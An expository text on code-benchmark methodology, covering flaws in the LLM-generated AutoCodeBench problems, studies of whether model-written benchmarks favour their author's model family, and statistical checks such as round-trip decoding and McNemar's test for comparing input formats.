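*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, with 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages, made without human annotators. A language model wrote the program first and the problem last, whereas QwQ's programs in CURE had to solve problems that people had already written. The tests are assertions about functions and classes, so no conversion to stdio is involved.

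### From a code snippet to a problem

For Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell, each problem goes through six steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rewrites a piece of real code from GitHub as a self-contained program. It also writes test inputs, up to three basic ones to show to the solver and at least seven hidden ones that include edge cases.
2. A sandbox runs the program in isolation on these inputs and records the outputs.
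3. DeepSeek-V3 combines the inputs and outputs into assertions, and the sandbox runs the program again to confirm that it passes them.
4. DeepSeek-V3 reads the program and the tests and writes the problem description, with the basic tests as examples.
5. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempts the problem ten times. If all ten attempts pass, the problem is too easy and drops out.
6. DeepSeek-R1-0528 reviews the description and the tests. Only problems whose tests fit the description remain.

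Chou and colleagues then sampled across 14 task categories for variety. For the other 14 languages, they had a model translate unused problems, programs and tests from the first six. Translation supplied 2,787 of the 3,920 problems, or 71%. Problems have an average of 9.6 tests each.

The sandbox computes the outputs because models often get them wrong when they work them out themselves on hard problems. This avoids those errors, but a bug in the model's program can still produce faulty tests.

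### What can go wrong when the description comes last

In AutoCodeBench, the description can omit or misstate what the program does. The program itself can't be wrong in the way a solution to an existing problem can, because it defines the right answer. The second run in step 3 can't reveal such a mismatch, because it only compares the program's outputs with its earlier ones.

Suppose the model writes this program:

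```python
def average_score(scores):
    if not scores:
        return -1
    return round(sum(scores) / len(scores))
```

It then describes the task as writing a function `average_score` that takes a list of whole-number scores and returns their average, rounded to the nearest whole number. The visible example is `average_score([3, 4, 5]) == 4`. The hidden tests include these two:

```python
assert average_score([]) == -1
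assert average_score([2, 3]) == 2
```

The description doesn't cover an empty list, for which 0, `None` or an error would all be reasonable. In the second test the average is 2.5, which Python's `round` turns into 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. A solver who rounds halves up, as schools usually teach, returns 3 and fails. If the description had specified rounding halves up, no program could both follow it and pass the test.

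A bug in the original program has the same effect. HumanEval's faulty date checker, which rejects the 31st of every month, would be a correct reference if the description mentioned that behavior, but not if it just asked whether a date is valid.

Faults like these lower pass@1, possibly by less for some models than for others. A model passes both tests above if its code happens to return −1 for empty lists and to use `round`. Models that tend to write code like DeepSeek-V3's are more likely to do that.

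The instructions for writing descriptions add to the risk. They require the model to give exact input and output formats but leave out unnecessary details and hints about the solution, and the −1 could count as part of the format or as something to leave out. The reviewer in step 6 should notice tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention, but its checklist exempts "reasonable edge cases", and an empty list is a typical edge case.

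Working in this order also lets the model derive the rules for valid input from the inputs it has already written, as the conference version of *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. If those inputs are all non-negative integers, the description can include that rule. This should prevent many of the invalid inputs that spoiled tests in CodeContests.

### Two published examples

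The conference version prints a JavaScript problem whose description contradicts itself. The function `octalToBinary` converts a number from base 8 to base 2, and the output "should not omit leading zeros". In the description's example, octal 7 should return "111" and not "111".

Each octal digit corresponds to three binary digits, so there are two obvious ways to write the result:

| Input | Keeping all leading zeros | Removing leading zeros | Expected output |
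|---|---|---|---|
| `123` | `001010011` | `1010011` | `1010011` |
| `0000` | 12 zeros | `0` | 10 zeros |

Neither reading passes both tests. The expected outputs fit a program that writes the first digit without padding and pads every later digit to three places, a rule that is not in the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 removed the leading zeros, as the visible example with `123` requires. Its program passes nine of the ten tests and fails on `0000`. Chou and colleagues present this failure as an error in the model's algorithm.

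Their other example is a Go function that finds the lowest common ancestor of two nodes in a tree. The problem description defines the `TreeNode` type, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a correct function without repeating the definition. The program failed, which Chou and colleagues count as missing functionality. LeetCode supplies such definitions to the solver, so it was reasonable to assume that the grader already had this one. Chou and colleagues meant both examples to illustrate sound problems that the model got wrong, though two hand-picked examples are not enough to estimate an error rate.

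### How many problems are faulty

Six professional annotators checked problems in the six languages that needed no translation. They judged whether the tests were correct and matched the description, and found 87.6% of the problems valid. The rate ranged from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. The most common fault was a description that left out details the tests depended on, such as a function name, a class name or the message required for an edge case.

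Chou and colleagues don't report how many problems the annotators checked. The annotators can't have checked every published problem in those languages, because Python has 196, and 163 or 164 valid ones would give 83.2% or 83.7%, not 83.5%. No one checked the translated languages, where translation could have added further faults.

The annotators also saw DeepSeek-R1's analysis of each problem. The model had already approved these problems in step 6, so its analysis could have led the annotators to overlook faults it had missed. Their instructions were to assume that the description was correct and to judge the tests against it. They would still catch a test that contradicted the description, but might not notice that a description had two reasonable readings.

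The conference version gives a second estimate. Chou and colleagues had another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, classify the 1,745 problems that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed. It attributed 538 of the failures to a faulty description or faulty tests, which is 31% of the failures and 13.7% of the benchmark. The most common label was "unreasonable test cases", which was the only label on 313 problems. An algorithm error was the only label on 218.

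Excluding the 538 problems raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 55.4% to 64.3%. This correction is probably too generous, because it removes faulty problems only if the model failed them. The 13.7% figure probably also underestimates the total share of faulty problems, because the classifier didn't examine problems that Claude Opus 4.1 had solved and it treated the `octalToBinary` failure as the model's error.

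### Problems that no model solved

In their 2025 paper, Chou and colleagues tested more than 30 models, which together solved 74.8% of the problems. The remaining 25.2%, or about 988 problems, are a mix of hard and faulty ones. Chou and colleagues interpret the 74.8% as a sign of how much models could still improve, but greater ability would not help a model pass a test that contradicts the problem description.

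The human check gives a rough idea of the mix:

| Language | Judged faulty | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.5% | 36.7% |
| C++ | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Java | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| JavaScript | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| Go | 14.0% | 30.9% |
| Shell | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| Average | 12.4% | 30.7% |

If no model solved any of the faulty problems, those problems would make up 40% of the unsolved ones in these languages. The true share is lower if models solved some faulty problems by luck or shared habits, and higher if the annotators missed faults. JavaScript has the most unsolved problems but the second-lowest share of faulty ones, so the faults the annotators found don't explain the differences between languages.

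Among the translated languages, the unsolved share ranges from 2.5% in Elixir to 47.2% in PHP. Elixir is much less common than PHP, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. Chou and colleagues point to the filter in step 5. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in less common languages, so the filter left many easy problems in them, which fits Elixir's low share. PHP's problems were translated from JavaScript ones, which also have a high unsolved share, and either difficulty or faults could have carried over.

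The same filter increases the share of faulty problems because it removes many sound ones but never removes a problem that no program can pass. In Python it removed 25.1% of problems. If 10% had been impossible beforehand, 13% of the remaining problems would be impossible, and the reviewer in step 6 would have to find them. The benchmark's difficulty label has a similar flaw because a problem counts as hard if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed all ten attempts. The 2,428 "hard" problems therefore include every impossible one that this model tried.

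In another experiment, models could read the sandbox's error messages and revise their programs up to three times. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 48.1% to 59.7%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's rose from 35.8% to 47.4%. Error messages help models fix ordinary bugs, but they can also reveal requirements missing from the problem description. In the paper's sample test function, the message for a failed assertion includes the expected value. A model that read "0 != -1" after testing an empty list would know what to return. Chou and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of repair.

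### What the Lite version removes

AutoCodeBench-Lite is a smaller set of 1,586 problems. To build it, Chou and colleagues counted how many models had solved each problem, dropped those solved by fewer than two, and filled the set from the rest, starting with the hardest. The set therefore excludes all the unsolved problems, whether they were hard or faulty, and many easy ones.

The PHP set shrinks from 199 problems to 60, largely because no model had solved 94 of the original problems. The Elixir set shrinks from 198 to 61 even though only 5 were unsolved, so most of the removed problems were probably easy.

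Two passes show that a problem can be solved, but not that its description is sound. If two models returned −1 for an empty list by default, `average_score` would stay in the set. The two passes may also not be independent, because the model pool includes several versions of the same models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without a reasoning stage. Dropping unsolved problems also removes sound problems that only a stronger model could solve, which are the most useful ones for comparing future models.

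Claude Opus 4 scores 64.5% on Lite and 52.4% on the full benchmark. The 12-point difference depends on how many easy, hard and faulty problems the selection removed, so it doesn't measure the effect of faults.

### Does the benchmark favour DeepSeek models?

Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models in the pipeline so that no other family would benefit. They expected the writing by DeepSeek-V3 and the review by DeepSeek-R1 to favour DeepSeek models somewhat. To offset this, they chose a DeepSeek model for the difficulty filter, which removes problems that this model solves easily.

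To measure the bias, they took 3,600 problems in the six untranslated languages and tested five models at each stage:

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

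AutoCodeBench concludes that the process may favour the DeepSeek family but that "the impact is minimal". The table supports this for the two filters. The two DeepSeek models were on average 0.9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 before filtering and 2.9 points behind afterwards, so the filters hurt them slightly more than the other two models.

The score increases after DeepSeek-R1's review show no consistent advantage for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most points, 7.5 against about 7 for Gemini and o3, but proportional increases are a fairer comparison because removing only problems that no model can solve raises every score by the same proportion. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 26%, DeepSeek-V3's by 23%, o3's by 24%, Gemini's by 22% and Qwen's by 29%. The review must have removed at least 22% of the problems, since Qwen's score could not otherwise have risen by 29%.

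The design can't measure any advantage that a model family gets from having written the problems. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the programs, tests and descriptions before the first measurement, so any benefit to its own family is already included in the first column, and no column covers problems written by another model. Before filtering, DeepSeek-V3 scores slightly higher than o3, a reasoning model that beats it afterwards. This could be a benefit of authorship, or it could mean that reasoning helps little on easy problems. Separating these explanations would require another company's model to write programs and descriptions from the same GitHub code.

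The sample also leaves out the 14 translated languages, but the main results allow a rough check on them. DeepSeek-R1's score relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro is 3.1 points better in those languages than in the six original ones, while its score relative to Claude Opus 4 is 0.5 points worse.

A training experiment in the conference version offers indirect evidence. Chou and colleagues trained two Qwen models on correct solutions that DeepSeek-V3 had written for problems from the same pipeline. If imitating DeepSeek-V3's habits were worth a lot on AutoCodeBench, the gains there should exceed those on FullStackBench and McEval, two manually annotated benchmarks that also cover many languages:

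| Model | AutoCodeBench | FullStackBench | McEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | +6.4 points | +6.6 points | +5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | +6.1 points | +1.6 points | +5.0 points |

The smaller model improved about equally on all three benchmarks. The larger model improved more on AutoCodeBench than on the other two, especially FullStackBench. Shared habits therefore seem unlikely to have a large effect, but a difference of about a point would not be detectable in results like these.

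On the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4 came first with 52.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.2%. Any bias toward DeepSeek models was therefore too small to put one in first place, but it could still have raised their scores above what they would have been on neutral problems. If DeepSeek-R1 would have scored 46% on neutral problems, the bias added about 4 points, enough to lift it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 48.7%, but not above Claude Opus 4.

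### Revisions and audits in 2026

The conference version added newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 55.4%, and the share of problems that at least one model solved rose only from 74.8% to 75.3%. One would expect such a small rise if many of the unsolved problems were faulty, although the two versions don't test the same set of models.

Tencent has also released AutoCodeBench V2, a revised benchmark of 1,000 problems. According to its README, the team refined the original problems using leading proprietary models and a sandbox. An update on 17 February 2026 fixed several bugs, and every model's score went up. Some earlier failures on the revised benchmark were therefore evaluation artefacts, but the README doesn't show how many there were or which models gained most. Using proprietary models to refine the problems could also bias the benchmark toward those models' conventions.

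No independent audit of AutoCodeBench seems to have appeared. Audits of other benchmarks show that descriptions often omit requirements even when the problem is written before the solution. Chou and colleagues noticed similar gaps in BigCodeBench, which has human annotators. An automated audit in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) later flagged 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks (57%). Three quarters of the issues it listed were serious enough to affect a verdict.

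*TestJack* (2026) reports underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose creators had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a revision of SWE-Bench Pro changed 75 of the 731 software engineering tasks because their tests were too narrow. The audits define faults differently, so these rates can't show whether AutoCodeBench's 12.4% is better or worse than usual.

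An average score may barely move even if many verdicts are wrong. *CodeAssay* (2026), another code benchmark, audited its own tasks and found 28 cases in which the tests required behaviour that the description didn't state, and 59 cases of weak tests. After the tasks were repaired, regrading 1,890 programs changed 9.0% of the verdicts. But 83 programs went from passing to failing and 87 went the other way, so the overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 points.

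*AutoCode* (Zhou et al., 2026) adds a safeguard that AutoCodeBench's pipeline lacks. It also generates new problems with a language model, but it writes both a reference solution and a simple brute-force one, then compares them on test cases to filter out malformed problems. In the `average_score` example, a second program written from the description alone would probably have returned something other than −1 for the empty list, but it might still have used `round`, especially if the same model wrote it.

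## DevBench: testing whether a benchmark favours the model that wrote it

Microsoft's *DevBench* (2026) has 1,800 code completion tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ and C#. Models from three companies wrote the tasks, which makes it possible to check whether a model's tasks favour models from the same company. AutoCodeBench's bias table could not show this for DeepSeek-V3, because no other company's model wrote problems for that benchmark. In DevBench, the tested model fills a gap in the code, given the code before it and often the code after it. Hidden assertions then check the result, so no format conversion is involved.

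GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks, 19 for every combination of the six languages and six task categories. All three received the same prompts and wrote the surrounding code, a correct completion and the assertions for each task. The DevBench team then dropped 89 candidates that failed to run, 41 that resembled tasks in public benchmarks and 122 that blinded human reviewers rejected. Between 87.3% and 88.0% of each generator's tasks survived.

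### What the regression holds constant

The simplest test of favouritism is whether a model scores higher on tasks written by models from its own family. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, ran this test with 53 samples from each of three generators. GPT-5 succeeded on 30.2% and 51.9% of the samples written by two OpenAI models, and on 26.4% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 was the only model tested, so Claude's samples may have been harder.

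Comparing model families on the same tasks has the opposite weakness, because one family may be better at everything. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models related to the generators scored 5.88 points higher than the others overall. Their lead was only 0.77 points larger on the model-written tasks than on the comparison tasks, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 1.95. The related models were stronger in general, with no clear extra advantage from authorship.

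DevBench's logistic regression adjusts for both. It predicts the probability p that a model passes a task:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{model}} + b_{\text{generator}} + c_{\text{language}} + d_{\text{category}} + e_{\text{length}} + \beta s$$

The first five terms account for the tested model's strength, the difficulty of each generator's tasks, the programming language, the task category and the completion length. The variable s is 1 if the tested model and the generator come from the same provider and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of sharing a provider. A β of 0.1 would raise a 40% chance of passing to 42.4%.

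Suppose an OpenAI model passes 50% of the tasks GPT-4o wrote and 40% of the tasks Claude wrote, while an Anthropic model passes 45% and 35%. Both do 10 points better on GPT-4o's tasks, so those tasks are easier and there is no sign of favouritism. If the Anthropic model instead passed 38% of Claude's tasks, its gap would fall to 7 points, 3 less than the OpenAI model's. Each model would then have an average advantage of 1.5 points on its own family's tasks.

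### The estimate and its precision

DevBench describes the same-family coefficient as small and not statistically significant. Confidence intervals were estimated by resampling the tasks, but the description of the test gives neither the coefficient nor its interval. The estimate could therefore be precise and near zero, or simply imprecise.

The size of the experiment gives a rough idea of how large an advantage the test could have missed. DevBench's main results cover nine models, which pass about a third of the tasks on average. If the regression used one result per model for each of the 2,052 candidates, the 95% interval should extend about 2 percentage points either side of the estimate. The test could then easily have missed a 1-point advantage but would almost certainly have detected a 5-point one.

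Even an advantage of that size could matter when scores are close. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves 32.6% of DevBench and Mistral Medium 3.5 solves 32.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a third of the tasks and no Mistral model wrote any, so an advantage of 1.5 points on those tasks would account for the 0.5-point lead.

The team also ranked the models separately on each generator's tasks. The lowest correlation between any two of these rankings was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. With nine models, a correlation of about 0.91 still allows one model to move two places and two other pairs of neighbours to swap.

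A single coefficient can also average out opposite effects. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, found that models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks. But GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher and GPT-5.4-mini 28.2, while MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 19 points lower. These raw gaps partly reflect how hard each family's tasks were. In DevBench, an advantage for OpenAI models could similarly cancel out a disadvantage for Anthropic's.

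Outsiders can't easily check this. Microsoft has released the tasks and five completions per task from each of the nine models, but the documented task format has no field for which model generated each task. Without that label, nobody can recompute the coefficient or estimate one for each family.

None of the three models that generated the tasks is among the nine tested. The regression pairs GPT-5.5 with tasks written by GPT-4o, for example, so it tests whether a benchmark favours the generator's successors rather than the generator itself. Two studies outside programming did test models on material the same models had written, and both found that it favoured them.

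### Translation benchmarks that put their maker first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, used machine translation to separate the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four less common languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The scores gave these average ranks, where lower is better and tied models share the better rank:

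| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model does better on its own benchmark than on the others. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.55.

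They then gave the models one role at a time. When the models only wrote the texts, a separate translation metric scored the results. When the models only judged, the texts came from a dataset written by people.

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

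Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. All three models show more bias when they both write and judge than when they only write, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 show slightly more when they only judge than when they do both. The judging test used different texts, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

The first row is closest to a code benchmark because no language model judges the answers. It shows a smaller bias, which Xu and colleagues trace to repetitive writing in languages the models know poorly. Gemini repeated phrases over and over in 22.3% of its texts, and it tended to repair such passages better than the other translators did. Keeping only the 50 most varied texts per model reduced the bias for all three. Claude's bias went from −0.205 on its most repetitive texts to 0.045 on its most varied, while GPT-4.1's only went from −0.296 to −0.195.

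Translating out of English produced much less self-bias. Gemini and Claude also showed much less on open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1 did not. Its bias was −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba, so a model's skill in the language doesn't fully explain self-bias.

Ranks can also make a tiny preference look large. In a test with Chinese texts, each model again gave itself the best score, but GPT-4.1's lead on its own benchmark was only 0.001 on a six-point scale.

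### Splitting self-bias into causes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measure self-bias in *SILENCER* using scores instead of ranks. They divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same benchmark, to adjust for the benchmark's difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written one. If a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, its ratio is 1.10. If it and the reference models all score 50% on the human-written benchmark, its ratio there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

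Seven models averaged a self-bias of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. The measure depends on a human benchmark that the models did not see in training, but Yuan and colleagues found that some models probably had seen the questions. This inflated their scores on the human benchmark and made them seem to do badly by comparison on model-written benchmarks in general.

They also isolated three causes by changing one part of a benchmark at a time. OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in the middle row:

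| Cause | Test | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects overlap, since in maths they add up to 0.137, more than the total of 0.103. But the answer key matters most, because models tend to repeat their own mistakes when they take the test. In the generated keys, o3-mini marked about 12% of the answers as wrong.

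SILENCER, the method that gives the paper its name, tries to remove each cause. The generators pool their ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct their keys. The method then combines their benchmarks, giving more weight to those that agree with the combined result. In the main maths experiment, self-bias changed as follows:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human benchmark |
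|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With pooled topics, rewording and corrected keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With several generators combined equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Combining generators reduced self-bias far more than repairing the questions did. Much of the reduction comes from dilution, because each model wrote only a fraction of the combined benchmark. In a separate experiment, an equal mix of three generators had a self-bias of 0.031, about a third of the self-bias of a single generator after the repairs. DevBench also mixes three generators, so any advantage a model family has on the tasks it wrote has only a third as much effect on its total score.

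### Which causes carry over to code

Scoring code with executed tests avoids a model judge's preference for its own family, which can be substantial. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had models from four families compare answers. Their average support for their own family's answers was 0.551, compared with 0.483 from the other judges, and the difference persisted after controls for quality, length and similarity. Tests can still reward an arbitrary choice that two related models share.

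The choice of problems carries over to code most directly. A model that must write a correct solution to each problem it generates may avoid problems it can't solve. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation, where a model's texts were easier to translate when it also had to write reference translations for them. In code, this would favour the generator's model family only if the avoided problems were also unusually hard for other models in that family.

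Using a model to select questions can also lower the scores of its own family. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used a panel of models to choose its grammar questions. Leaving a family's own panel member out of the selection raised scores for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI models by 0.07 to 0.12 relative to other models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models from the same family that were not on the panel gained too. AutoCodeBench's difficulty filter may have lowered DeepSeek models' scores in the same way.

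Wording had the smallest effect in SILENCER, but a vague description can matter more in code because the tests accept only one exact behaviour. DevBench's prompt for C++ library tasks requires at least one edge case that the comments don't spell out. In a published TypeScript task, the function `pipeline` takes a value and passes it through a series of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote strict type declarations that covered only one, two or three steps. A hidden test called `pipeline(1)` with no steps, so the program failed to compile. DeepSeek V4 Pro's version accepted any number of steps, as the reference did, and passed. A generator that usually writes the flexible version is more likely to include such a test, and a related model with the same habit is more likely to pass it.

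The problem of wrong expected outputs applies here only in part. Running a program to get the output, as AutoCodeBench does, avoids the slips that probably caused many of the wrong answers in SILENCER's maths keys. But the program can still have bugs, and these can favour models that share them, as in the shared-error formula for CURE. DevBench's human reviewers may have caught some of these bugs, but their stated criteria (usefulness, realism, category and complexity) did not include whether the assertions were correct.

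Repetitive writing seems unlikely to matter in DevBench's six widely used languages. It could matter more in languages such as OCaml or Fortran, where models perform less well, but none of these studies tested that.

### How far the findings disagree

DevBench found no significant favouritism, while Xu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found it in most of their tests. Results elsewhere are also mixed. In *BenchBench* (2026), most model families did slightly better on computer science questions they had written, but Claude and Qwen3 models did worse. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports almost no bias across four generator families, and none of the four came first on its own benchmark. But its measure compares a family's average accuracy with that of the other families, so a weak family could benefit from having written the benchmark and still appear unbiased.

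Given the size of the effects, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. SILENCER's two causes of bias other than the answer key add up to about 0.045 in maths and 0.014 in language understanding. On DevBench, where the average score is about 33%, biases of that size would raise a family's score on its own tasks by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which the regression could easily have missed. The full maths bias of 0.103 would add about 3.5 points, which the regression would probably have detected.

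The advantage should be even smaller for GPT-4o's successors than for GPT-4o itself, because newer models have different training and make different mistakes. DevBench's result is reasonable evidence against a large average advantage for newer models from the same provider when people review the tasks and solutions are graded by running tests. It provides little evidence about AutoCodeBench, where DeepSeek-V3 wrote every original problem and was then evaluated on the benchmark.

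## How to check a converted benchmark and its reference answers

Many of the questions these cases leave open can be answered without a new benchmark. CURE's converted MBPP problems, the code for Multi-LCB, and the original function problems are all public. Anyone with modest computing power can run the checks the papers left out.

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. Otherwise, an undetected damaged test will be mistaken for an effect of format later, in a comparison of models that takes much more effort to run.

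| Check on the conversion | What it finds | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode every converted input | Lost boundaries, types and empty values | A short decoder, minutes of computing | Wrong expected outputs |
| Run known solutions in both formats | Damaged tests | A few lines of code per problem | Layouts that a solver could not have guessed |
| Regrade stored outputs by value | Rejections over spacing or number format | No new model runs | Faults in the input |
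| Give models both formats | The size of the effect on scores | One extra run per model | The cause |
| Sort the failures | The cause | Hours of reading | Errors that look like another kind |

### Decoding the converted inputs

A round-trip test turns each converted input back into arguments and compares them with the originals. It needs a decoder, a program that applies the conversion rule in reverse and knows the type of each argument:

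```python
for args, text in zip(original_inputs, released_inputs):
    if repr(decode(text, types)) != repr(args):
        print("Not recovered:", args)
```

Here `repr` gives the written form of a value. Comparing the values with `==` would miss some losses, because Python treats `1`, `1.0` and `True` as equal. The text should come from the released file rather than a fresh conversion, so that the test also catches damage from saving or loading, such as a trimmed blank line.

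If CURE's rule turns `[[1, 2], [3]]` into `1 2 3`, the decoder cannot determine where the first row ends, and the test flags the problem. Some flagged problems will still work. For example, if the task is to add up all the numbers, the answer is 6 wherever the rows end. A problem is certainly broken if two of its test cases have the same input text but different expected outputs. A search for duplicate inputs finds these problems without a decoder.

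A decoder for Multi-LCB would be simple because Ivanova and colleagues sort the LeetCode tasks into three groups: single values, flat lists, and tasks with exactly one two-dimensional array. Their converter is meant to process future LiveCodeBench releases, which might include inputs that the current tests may lack, such as lists of strings that contain spaces. It would therefore be worth decoding random arguments as well as the stored ones.

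### Known solutions and the comparator

MBPP includes a correct function for nearly every problem. A few added lines that decode the input, call the function and print the result let it run against the converted tests as well as the original assertions. If it passes the assertions but fails the converted tests, the conversion introduced an error; if it fails both, the error predates the conversion.

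The same run should also include programs known to be wrong, many of which can be made by small edits to the correct function, such as replacing `<=` with `<`. If a wrong program fails the original function-call tests but passes the converted stdio tests, the conversion has weakened the tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports both how often each method of writing tests fails correct code and how often it catches bugs. A converted benchmark needs both figures too, because a comparator that accepted every output would pass every check that used only correct programs.

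The added lines can hide a fault in the prompt, though, because whoever writes them knows the conversion rule and the tested model has only the prompt. For a sample of problems, a programmer who has seen only the prompt should write the code that reads the input. If that code crashes on `1 2 3 12` because it expects a length first, the prompt probably needs to describe the input layout.

An evaluator can test the comparator separately by grading the stored outputs twice, once as text and once as parsed values. The difference between the two scores shows how many points depend on the comparator.

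| Printed | Expected | Return type | Compared as text | Compared as values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2.0` | `2` | Number | Reject | Accept |
| `0.30000000000000004` | `0.3` | Number | Reject | Accept, within a small tolerance |
| `[1, 2]` | `1 2` | List of integers | Reject | Accept, if the parser allows brackets |
| `007` | `7` | String | Reject | Reject |

The last row shows why the comparator needs the return type. Whether it should allow brackets depends on the prompt. If the prompt specified numbers separated by spaces, rejecting the brackets is fair.

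Parsing the values doesn't help when a problem has several right answers. *Solvita* (2026), which presents a system for solving contest problems, has a model write a checker that verifies an output without comparing it with a reference. For a task that accepts any shortest path, such a checker would confirm that the path exists and has the right length.

### The same problems in both formats

None of this measures the effect on scores. For that, the same model has to attempt the same problems both ways. Suppose it makes one attempt per format at each of 400 problems:

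| | Solved through stdio | Not solved through stdio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved as a function | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Not solved as a function | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The model solves 60% of the problems as functions and 55% through stdio. The 5-point gap comes entirely from 40 problems, 30 solved only as functions and 10 only through stdio. The other 360 have the same result in both formats, so they don't show which format is harder.

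McNemar's test is the standard way to judge whether a split like 30 to 10 could easily be chance. Jadhav and colleagues used it to compare prompts on the same 164 HumanEval+ problems. If format made no difference, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then average 0, with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. The actual difference is 20, which is 3.2 standard deviations. Squaring that gives the test statistic:

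$$\frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

The p-value is about 0.002, so a split at least this uneven would happen about twice in 1,000 experiments if format had no effect.

The 360 agreements do affect the size of the gap, because they count toward the total number of problems. A difference of 20 problems is 5 percentage points on a 400-problem benchmark but only 1 point on a 2,000-problem benchmark. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.9 to 8.1 points.

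Pairing makes the experiment much more sensitive. If the 60% and the 55% came from two separate sets of 400 problems, the p-value would be about 0.15, because some of the gap could come from one set being harder. Qing and colleagues' EffiBench-X doesn't include any problem in both formats, so nobody can apply McNemar's test to its gap.

The formula is an approximation, and it gets less accurate as the number of disagreements falls. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which only the first method is right on 8 and only the second is right on 1. The formula gives a p-value of 0.020, but the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.039. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the two calculations gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 for one pair of models, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. *Policies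 Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares ways of detecting AI-written text, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. With modern software, there's little reason not to use it every time.

Detecting a small gap between two formats takes many problems. If the formats disagree on 10% of problems, as they do here, an experiment needs about 2,000 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. The 381 functional problems in LiveCodeBench version 5 would give the same chance of detecting a gap of about 4.5 points.

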